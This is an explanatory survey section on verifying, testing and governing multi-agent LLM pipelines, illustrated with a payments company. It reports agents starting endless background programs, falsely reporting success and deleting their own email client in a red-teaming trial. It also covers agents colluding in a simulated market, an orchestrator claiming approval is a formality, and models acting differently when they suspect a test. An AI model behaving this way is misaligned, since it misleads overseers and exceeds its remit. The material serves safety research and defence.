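With more agents, a computer can find the best such floor by linear programming, a standard method for minimising a quantity under linear constraints. Four agents that each either succeed or fail have 2⁴ = 16 possible joint outcomes. Among all the ways of assigning probabilities to these outcomes that fit the measurements, the program finds the smallest possible chance that all four succeed. Because the measurements come from a limited number of runs, Bhardwaj and colleagues replace each measured rate with a confidence interval. The floor then holds with 95% confidence if the runs are independent draws from the same kind of work.

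They tried this on 717 missions with four agents, all of which succeeded together 53.3% of the time:

| Measurements used | Floor |
|---|---|
| Each agent and each pair (10 rates) | 0.2455 |
| Each agent, pair and group of three (14 rates) | 0.4116 |

The second floor is much more useful than the first, and no method could get a higher one from the same intervals. But all four agents in this test had worked on the same missions, so the researchers could have simply counted the missions on which all four succeeded, which would give a floor of about 0.50. Linear programming is worthwhile when a company has run its agents together in smaller groups but not yet as an entire pipeline.

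Fitting a statistical model of how agents' failures coincide, a more obvious approach, can produce badly wrong bounds. In simulations, Bhardwaj and colleagues used a common model that matched the failure rate of every agent and every pair, but not the rate at which all three failed together. Its 95% lower bound was correct in only 36% of simulations with 250 missions and 1% with 2,000. The bound did worse with more data because it moved closer to the wrong value.

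Companies also tend to stop testing when the results look good, which makes an ordinary confidence interval unreliable. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a test that allows this. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies the score after each run by

1 + λ(y − p₀),

where *y* is 1 if the run complied and 0 if not, p₀ is the reliability to beat, and λ is a number chosen before the run. If the chance of complying never exceeds p₀ in any run, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the company watches. With p₀ = 0.8 and λ = 0.625, each compliant run multiplies the score by 1.125 and each violation halves it, so 26 compliant runs in a row are enough. With p₀ = 0.99 and λ = 1, the company would need 302 in a row, and a single violation would divide the score by 100.

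All these figures apply only to the models, topology and kind of work that the company tested.

### Three layers around one agent

The stages of a guarantee need not be different agents. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose three layers of checks around a single agent, each with its own contract. Their example is a care robot that visits residents' rooms:

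| Layer | What it checks | Robot | Payments equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Whether the plan fits the request and the rules | No visits during rest hours | The plan waits for the manager's approval |
| Operational | Whether current conditions are ones in which the agent may act | Room 15 is closed for a procedure | Today's sanctions lists have loaded |
| Functional | Whether each action stays safe while it happens | The arm's force stays within its limit | Each payment matches the approved batch |

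The user layer's guarantee serves as the operational layer's assumption, and the operational layer's guarantee serves as the functional layer's assumption. Bensalem and colleagues argue that all three layers are necessary because the information for each check becomes available at a different time. For example, a review of the robot's plan cannot establish that a resident will not step into the corridor later.

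If U, O and F are the events that the three guarantees hold, the chance that all of them hold is

P(U) × P(O, given U) × P(F, given U and O).

This product is exact and does not assume independence, because each factor is conditional on the earlier layers succeeding. The company would have to estimate these conditional rates from its own runs. Bensalem and colleagues list this as an open problem, since each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it.

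One of their other formulas is wrong as printed. It gives a lower bound on the chance that the system is safe, and it adds the chances that each pair of layers fails together. Suppose all three layers always fail in the same 10% of runs. The formula then gives 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 + 0.3 = 1, which would mean the system never fails, but it fails in 10% of runs. Adding the chances for any two of the three pairs gives a valid bound, here 0.9. The mistake matters most if one model runs several layers, because the layers are then most likely to fail together.

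The proposal is a position paper without experiments, and its framework covers only one agent. For several agents, Bensalem and colleagues suggest adding a layer that would trace every incoming instruction to a person authorized to give it. This layer would reject the orchestrator's message that approval is a formality, but nobody has worked out what it would guarantee.

### Checking every path through a workflow

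In model checking, a program explores every state that a simplified description of the system can reach, and either confirms that none of them breaks a rule or returns a path to one that does. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to pipelines whose developers have fixed the possible steps in advance. Its software reads the workflow from the code of four common agent frameworks and turns it into a graph, in which nodes are steps and arrows show which step may follow which.

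The software checks that no payment can bypass the manager by removing every human-approval step from the graph and searching for a route from the start to the payment tool. It reports any route it finds. For rules about order, it combines the graph with a small automaton that records what has happened so far. With eight steps and three automaton states ("not approved", "approved" and "violation"), there are at most 24 combinations to explore.

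Xavier and colleagues tested the software on 18 workflows they had written, some with known kinds of mistakes planted in them. It found all the planted structural defects, such as a step with no exit. It also found that an email workflow could skip human review, which ten random runs had missed. Checking a graph with 5,000 steps took about a tenth of a second. Because the researchers wrote the workflows, the results don't show how common such defects are. *Lean4Agent* (2026) argues that current models seldom make structural mistakes. If so, a tool like this would find fewer defects in workflows that models write.

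The guarantee covers only the graph, not what the agents write. A graph with an arrow from the manager's step to the payment step passes the test even if the software follows that arrow after the manager says no. The proof also does not hold if an agent can start new subagents during a run, because the graph is then no longer the one the software checked.

These checks are fast because the graph leaves out almost all detail, including the data. They quickly become impractical when the data is added. If each of 30 invoices can be unread, screened, approved or paid, there are 4³⁰ combinations, about a billion billion. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of specification and verification methods, none of the studies it covers shows model checking at the scale of realistic long tasks, which may involve hundreds of actions.

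Researchers can also prove that a monitor is correct without exploring the system it watches. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) does this for workflows in which several agents exchange messages. A condition on one agent's choice can refer to earlier events visible to that agent, including events elsewhere that it could know about through messages. The computer-checked proof shows that the monitor evaluates such conditions correctly, but not that they are the right conditions.

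### Tool calls that carry their own proofs

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires an agent to submit a formal proof with every tool call, showing that the call satisfies the contract's constraints. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, a 1997 design in which a program is supplied with a proof of its own safety. The agent has to find the proof, which is much harder than checking it. The company doesn't have to trust the agent, but it does have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the models of the tools.

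The Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent must prove. Let C be the constraints, and let D(s, s′) mean that, according to a model of the tool, the call could take the system from state *s* to state *s′*. For every state *s* that satisfies C and fits what the agent can see, the agent has to prove two things:

- there is at least one *s′* with D(s, s′), so the model covers this call
- every *s′* with D(s, s′) satisfies C.

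Suppose C is the 50,000-dollar monthly limit, the ledger shows 30,000, and the bank may charge a fee of up to 50. To pay 15,000, an agent must prove that 30,000 + 15,000 + 50 ≤ 50,000, which is easy. If it tries to pay 30,000 instead without a second signature, the corresponding statement is false, so no proof exists. The agent can still choose which invoices to pay and in what order, since the contract limits only the total.

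Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, once a contract has started, its constraints hold at every moment until it closes. This is true whatever calls and proofs the agent submits, even if it is trying to cheat. They have also formalised the work in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The theorem has four conditions:

1. The checker accepts only correct proofs.
2. The model of each tool includes everything that can happen during a call, including changes that the agent didn't cause.
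3. The Airlock's own control routine starts the contract in a state that satisfies the constraints, and keeps them satisfied between calls.
4. The Airlock runs as designed, and reads the state correctly after each operation.

None of these conditions concerns the agent, so the guarantee still holds if the agent's underlying model is replaced. The second condition is the hardest to meet in a payments company. If another payments agent can pay the same supplier through a different system, the tool's model has to allow for that payment. The first agent could then prove that it stays within the limit only if something restricts what the second agent can spend.

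The paper develops the method for one agent under one contract, but the theorem does not depend on what produces the calls. In principle, a team of agents could replace the single agent, as long as all the team's actions on the outside world pass through one Airlock. The team could then lose rules in handoffs, or its agents could persuade each other to make a mistake, without breaking the monthly limit. The guarantee would not cover messages inside the team, such as an account number that the orchestrator sends to the screening agent, unless those messages also went through the Airlock as tool calls.

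Some clauses need judgement. In the paper's main example, a travel agency's agent may book only hotels that suit the family. The two sides agree beforehand on an "expert", such as a particular model with a fixed prompt, whose rating they will accept. The agent must prove that the recorded rating is at least 7 out of 10. The agent can't keep asking the expert until it gets a higher rating, because the Airlock stores the first one. The proof shows only that the expert gave this rating, so the family still depends on the expert being right.

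### Does a proof cover the right thing?

The main objection to all these methods is that a proof covers the specification, which may differ from what people wanted. *Agentproof* unintentionally includes an example among its fifteen sample policies, a rule for deployment approval that Xavier and colleagues trace to standard controls on changes to software. They write it as "deploy → F approve", which requires an approval at some point after the deployment. The software would therefore correctly verify a workflow that deploys first and asks the manager later, even though the company wanted approval before deployment.

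Better notation would fix that mistake, but not every ethical aim can be written as a formula. The travel agent could satisfy every clause while booking a hotel rated 7 that pays the agency a commission, when one rated 9 costs the same. The payments agents could follow all four rules and still mislead a small supplier about why its money is late. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that enforcement can't fix an agreement with the wrong content. They suggest reusing expert-reviewed clauses for common operations such as payments, which would help with careless wording but not with aims that nobody knows how to formalise.

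A guarantee can be worth having even if it covers only part of what matters. For example, if every payment needs a proof that it respects a monthly limit of 50,000 dollars on unsigned payments to one supplier, the agents can't exceed that limit even if they misread an invoice, lose an instruction or persuade one another that the limit doesn't apply. This bounds a particular harm without requiring anyone to define ethical behaviour. *Agent Contracts* (2026) takes a similar approach to computing resources and time, with rules that limit what agents can pass on when they delegate.

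The reply works best for harms that software can recognise from an action and its effects, such as an excessive payment or a file that reaches the wrong person. It does much less for honesty or fairness, where a proof can establish at most that some person or model made a judgement. Bhardwaj and colleagues also warn that people may trust a certificate too much. A company that describes its pipeline as verified should therefore name the clauses it has proved, the assumptions behind them and the version of the system they apply to. Otherwise the manager might stop checking for duplicate invoices because of a proof about spending limits.

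## Testing before use and limits during use

A company has to run the pipeline to find failures that its proofs do not cover, preferably before the pipeline handles real money. The company also needs limits that contain the damage from failures the tests miss.

### Six failures and four stages

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a method for "governed" systems, in which one organisation configures and deploys all the agents. It starts from six ways in which such systems fail. The payments company could test for them as follows:

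| Failure | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent makes an odd mistake and the others build on it | Change 10,500 dollars to 105,000 in the records agent's list, and see whether any agent notices |
| Communication failure | Agents lose or misread information | Mark a batch "reviewed" but not approved, and see whether the payments agent releases it |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models share blind spots | Give every agent the same disguised duplicates, then change the model in one role |
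| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce one another's errors | Have an agent judge an invoice alone, then after reading two wrong verdicts |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent misjudges what the others know | Tell only the records agent about a supplier's new owner, and see whether it passes this on |
| Mixed motives | Agents pursue their own targets at the group's expense | Give the payments agent a target for speed and the screening agent one for thoroughness |

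Communication can fail even when every message is accurate. In an invented example from Reid and colleagues, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. An agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally, which overloads the substation.

The company would run its tests in four stages, each closer to real use:

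| Stage | In the payments company | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Invented invoices and an imitation bank | How errors spread over many steps | Trouble with messy documents, long use or tools that the simulation leaves out |
| Sandbox | Copies of real records, with no connection to the bank | Whether the agents cope with realistic work | How real suppliers and managers respond |
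| Pilot | A few small payments under close supervision | Real replies, delays and costs | Failures that the extra supervision prevents |
| Monitored deployment | All payments | Rare failures and gradual changes | Anything that nobody monitors |

If two stages give different results, Reid and colleagues advise finding out why before going further. The pilot needs particular care, because people who watch the agents closely may fix coordination problems without realizing it. The company could run the last weeks of the pilot with only the supervision it plans to keep.

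Reid and colleagues describe simulation as the main method of testing before deployment. An agent's behaviour depends on all the messages it has received, which a tester can't reproduce with single prompts. Testers can also break things on purpose, for example by making the ledger unavailable or replacing one agent with a faulty one. This exposes rare failures faster than waiting for them. Because developers have deadlines, Reid and colleagues recommend giving this work to an independent team or rewarding testers for finding real problems.

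The method estimates how likely each failure is but leaves each organisation to judge how much it would matter. It mainly covers agents that fail through incompetence, and covers agents that deceive their testers in much less detail.

### Designing a test of the whole pipeline

A test of the whole pipeline needs a baseline. Besides a single agent on the same task, Reid and colleagues suggest human teams, known best solutions and the system's own earlier results. A payments company probably knows how often its staff pay the wrong supplier, and that error rate may be the most useful baseline if the agents will take over their work.

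Testers should score finished work and broken rules separately for each run. In MasDrift, the arrangement of agents that completed the most tasks also took the most reserved actions, and a single combined score could have hidden this. Testers should score violations from the whole trace, using code where possible. If a language model does some of the scoring, people should label a sample of the same traces to check its scores. Reid and colleagues advise repeating that check whenever the tasks, the arrangement of agents or the models change.

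A good test also penalises needless caution, which it can do with pairs of similar cases that call for different responses. In one pair, both suppliers have names resembling an entry on the sanctions list, but one is the listed firm and the other has a registration number showing that it is a different firm. In another pair, the month's total is just above 50,000 dollars in one case and just below it in the other. If the team earns a point only when it handles both cases in a pair correctly, a team that refers everything to the manager scores zero despite being right in half the cases, while random guessing would score 25%.

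One run of each case is not enough to find rare failures. A failure that occurs in 1% of runs has only an 18% chance of appearing at least once in 20 independent runs. The company would need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

Failures may also be more common in real use than in simulation. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated rate by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less realistic. They don't say how to calculate the factor, and if the simulation produced no failures, the result is still zero. The company could instead start from the highest failure rate consistent with its results. After 300 runs without a failure, that is about 1% at 95% confidence, so a safety factor of 3 would give 3%, which is far too high for unapproved payments.

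### A live trial

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave agents email accounts, a chat server, file storage and access to the command line. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.6 or the open model Kimi K2.5. Several of the failures involved impersonation or other attacks, but some requests that led to trouble could also arise in ordinary work:

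- A researcher asked an agent to monitor a file. It started two background programs that would run forever, and reported that the set-up was complete.
- A researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages and ask a follow-up question each time. They continued for at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens and began designing a coordination protocol that nobody had requested.
- An agent agreed to delete an email but had no tool for it. With the researcher's approval, it reset its own email program and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still on the provider's server, and the agent could no longer use its account.

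People misread the agents too. Before the nine-day exchange, the agents' owner had shut one of them down because it seemed stuck in an endless conversation, when a person had actually been prompting the agents every few messages.

Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures exist, not to estimate how often they happen. A person initiated most of the agents' actions, many of the cases involved only one agent, and few companies would give an agent such free use of a computer. The false reports of success are still a useful warning. After each batch, the payments company should check the bank's record of payments sent instead of relying on the payments agent's message.

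### Finding the agent and step at fault

After a failed run, someone has to work out which agent went wrong and when. Researchers call this failure attribution. They usually look for the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, compared eight attribution methods on 1,228 failed runs, with the same model making the judgements. The table shows how often two of the methods named the right agent and the right step. One reads the whole trace at once. The other is BLADE, their own method, which also checks important handoffs:

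| Failed runs | Whole trace: agent / step | BLADE: agent / step |
|---|---|---|
| Natural failures, hand-built teams | 50.0% / 24.1% | 58.6% / 31.0% |
| Natural failures, automatically built teams | 64.3% / 50.0% | 66.7% / 54.0% |
| Planted errors, Magentic-One | 80.4% / 78.7% | 84.0% / 80.9% |
| Planted errors, DyLAN | 59.9% / 52.6% | 59.2% / 56.6% |
| Planted errors, MetaGPT | 46.9% / 54.3% | 65.4% / 65.4% |

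BLADE checks whether the receiving agent used its source faithfully at each handoff it selects. This helps distinguish an agent that introduces an error from one that passes it on. In one run, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy. Knowing which steps depended on which others did not reliably help by itself, but adding the handoff checks raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points on the four sets of runs where Guo and colleagues tested this.

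Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. The last three rows use Who&When Pro, a benchmark made by inserting an error into successful runs and keeping the runs that then fail (*ReCast*, 2026). The right answer is known, but the insertion can leave clues. In 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs, only the planted step differed from the orchestrator's log. Guo and colleagues removed that log before testing, but *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also warns of cues in this benchmark.

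Failures are harder to locate in long runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9% of failed software tasks and came within three steps in 48.7%. This is accurate enough to suggest where an engineer should start reading, but not to decide which agent to blame. Specialised training can help. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (2026), Su, Zhang and colleagues developed a model with 9 billion parameters together with its harness. On one benchmark, it named the right agent about 14 points more often than the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

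A high score can also mean very little. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. They recommend reporting the lift

L = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best rule that looks only at position.

If a method is right 80% of the time and always answering "the last step" is right 75% of the time, the method is only 5 percentage points better.

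Many failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs by customer-service agents and found a step that made success impossible in only 66 (11.1%). In the others, the agent stopped while it could still have finished the task. The payments pipeline could fail similarly if no agent searches for a supplier's new owner. The payment that broke the rule would be easy to find, but several agents could have prevented it at several points. According to *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), even human annotators may reasonably disagree about which steps caused a failure.

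The company can make investigations easier by recording what each agent received as well as what it wrote. According to *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), attribution on the benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) improved by up to 76.5% when investigators had full traces instead of only outputs.

### Links, models and stop conditions

Removing links between agents can stop an error from spreading, but it can also stop a correction. Bisconti and colleagues describe this trade-off but don't test it in an experiment. If the screening agent can reach the payments agent only through the orchestrator, a wrong "clear" reaches fewer agents, but so does the message that withdraws it. The company could keep few links for routine work and still let every agent place a hold on a payment directly.

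Companies can also mix models to keep agents from making the same mistake, but this is a weak safeguard unless they measure how often the models fail together. Different vendors often train their models on much of the same text, and in the tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, most of the overlap in failures remained after switching to another vendor's model.

Caps do not depend on the agents' judgement. For the payments pipeline, the harness or the bank's software could enforce:

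- a maximum payment per supplier and per batch
- a maximum number of agents and levels of delegation
- a maximum number of messages and tool calls
- a time after which no agent may start a payment.

A cap on the number of agents also limits how many actions can go wrong.

The harness has to end the run, because an agent may keep responding after it decides to stop. In the live trial, one agent announced more than a dozen times that it would no longer respond, but it replied whenever someone new addressed it because it had no way to mute the conversation. The harness also has to end the run safely. If it stops the agents after a payment but before the ledger entry, the next run may pay the same invoice again. A better design blocks new payments and lets the agents finish recording those already made.

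### A filter outside the agents

A company can also filter what an orchestrator sends to other agents. *Ethical Coordination of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (de Curtò, de Zarzà and Calafate, 2026) tested such a filter in a network of 30 agents running Llama 3.3 70B. The agents repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours, and a coordinator sent out messages encouraging cooperation. Before each message, the system drew up several plans, and the researchers often added manipulative ones. The filter rejected any plan labelled as exaggerated, misleading, based on fear or too intense.

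They measured success with an "Ethical Cooperation Score",

ECS = C × A × I × F.

C is the share of agents that cooperate. A stands for autonomy, which falls when messages persuade agents or provoke a backlash. I is integrity, which is 1 for factual claims, 0.2 for exaggerated ones and 0 for misleading ones. F is fairness, which falls as the gap in cooperation between well-connected and poorly connected agents grows. The main experiment gave these results:

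| | Bans and ranking | Bans only | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.300 | 0.297 | 0.277 |
| Autonomy | 0.728 | 0.708 | 0.856 |
| Integrity | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Fairness | 0.823 | 0.812 | 0.848 |
| ECS | 0.176 | 0.169 | 0.000 |

The zero in the last row follows from the definition. Without a filter, the system chose misleading plans, so integrity (I) was zero, which made the whole product zero. When de Curtò and colleagues left integrity out of the formula and used data from five repetitions, the unfiltered system scored slightly higher, by 0.012. All of the measurable effect came from the fixed bans, and ranking the remaining plans by risk added nothing significant.

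The advantage held with five models and three network shapes, which is reassuring but unsurprising, because the filter worked on the plans and did not depend on the agents. Its task was also easy, since each plan was already labelled with the kind of claim it made, and a model wrote the message only after the filter had chosen a plan. The experiment therefore shows that code can enforce a ban on plans with a particular label, but not that it can recognise a misleading message. In the payments pipeline, a similar filter could stop account numbers from leaving finance, but it could not determine whether "approval is a formality" was true.

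### Written principles against enforced fines

Published rules with penalties are a further option. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested them in a simulated market where two firms, each run by an agent, repeatedly decided how much of two products to make. The agents could not talk to each other, but they could learn to divide the market, with each firm concentrating on one product. There were three versions:

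- **No rules:** the agents simply tried to make a profit.
- **Written principles:** their prompts included a fixed text that banned collusion.
- **Enforced rules:** ordinary code watched the market for signs of collusion and imposed warnings, fines and suspensions from a published list. Each round, the agents received a notice about their status.

Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of 200 dollars. The reasoning is that a penalty deters a profit-seeking agent if

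p × S ≥ Δπ,

where *p* is the chance of a penalty, S is its expected cost and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion brings in an extra 100 dollars and the firm has a 50% chance of a penalty, the penalty has to cost at least 200.

Each version had 90 runs. The researchers rated collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe):

| | No rules | Written principles | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
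| Average collusion rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written principles made little difference on average. With GPT-5 Mini in both firms, the rating rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The enforced rules lowered the rating in all six combinations of models. Using different models in the two firms did not prevent collusion. Without rules, the three mixed pairs averaged 3.22, and the same-model pairs averaged 2.98.

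The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the fines, because the agents under enforced rules also received fresh notices every round, and no version had notices without penalties. The code that imposed the fines checked for high concentration and specialisation, which were also the basis of the collusion rating, so some firms may have learned to stay below the thresholds without competing much harder. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could game fixed thresholds.

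The agents in this market compete for profit, whereas those in a payments pipeline are supposed to cooperate and have no money to lose, so a fine would have little effect on them. The closest equivalent is to suspend an agent's access to the payment tool after a violation, which protects the company even if the agent's behaviour does not change. Written principles had little effect in this market but may work better in a payments pipeline. In customer-service tests by Xiao and colleagues, a written procedure in the prompt blocked most forbidden tasks. Written rules probably work worst when breaking them helps an agent reach its goal, as collusion did here and as paying early would for an agent with a speed target.

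### When models, tasks and scale change

Reid and colleagues treat an agent with a new prompt or tool as a different agent, and recommend new tests after every software update. They also suggest repeating the tests with prompts that are reworded but keep the same meaning. If the failure rate changes a lot, the original result depended on the exact wording and is a poor guide to real use.

Results from older models can overstate or understate the risk from newer ones. The market experiment used small models such as GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A stronger model might follow the written principles more closely, or it might find a way to collude that the code does not detect. Results also depend on the task. Mythos Preview teams fell far behind a single agent on the sepsis task but only slightly behind on the news task. A pipeline that passes tests on supplier payments therefore still needs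 separate tests for customer refunds.

Larger systems have more ways to fail. Four agents form 6 pairs that could misunderstand each other, and twelve form 66. De Curtò and colleagues obtained similar results with 100 agents, but their filter applied to one coordinator, however many agents it addressed. The market experiment had only two firms, and the paper lists larger markets as future work. Rare failures also become more likely as a pipeline runs more often, even if its size stays the same. A failure with a 1 in 1,000 chance per batch has a 22% chance of happening at least once in 250 daily batches.

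Models may also behave differently when they infer that someone is testing them, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite evidence of this. Running the same test more often does not solve the problem. Comparing sandbox traces with traces from real work might reveal the difference if the cases are similar.

Changing a model doesn't affect a cap in the bank's software, but it may make the failure rate from an old test inaccurate. The company should keep a fixed set of test cases, add every failure it discovers, and run the whole set again before each change takes effect. If the company replaces the model behind the orchestrator, it should test the new pipeline in the sandbox before letting it release any money.
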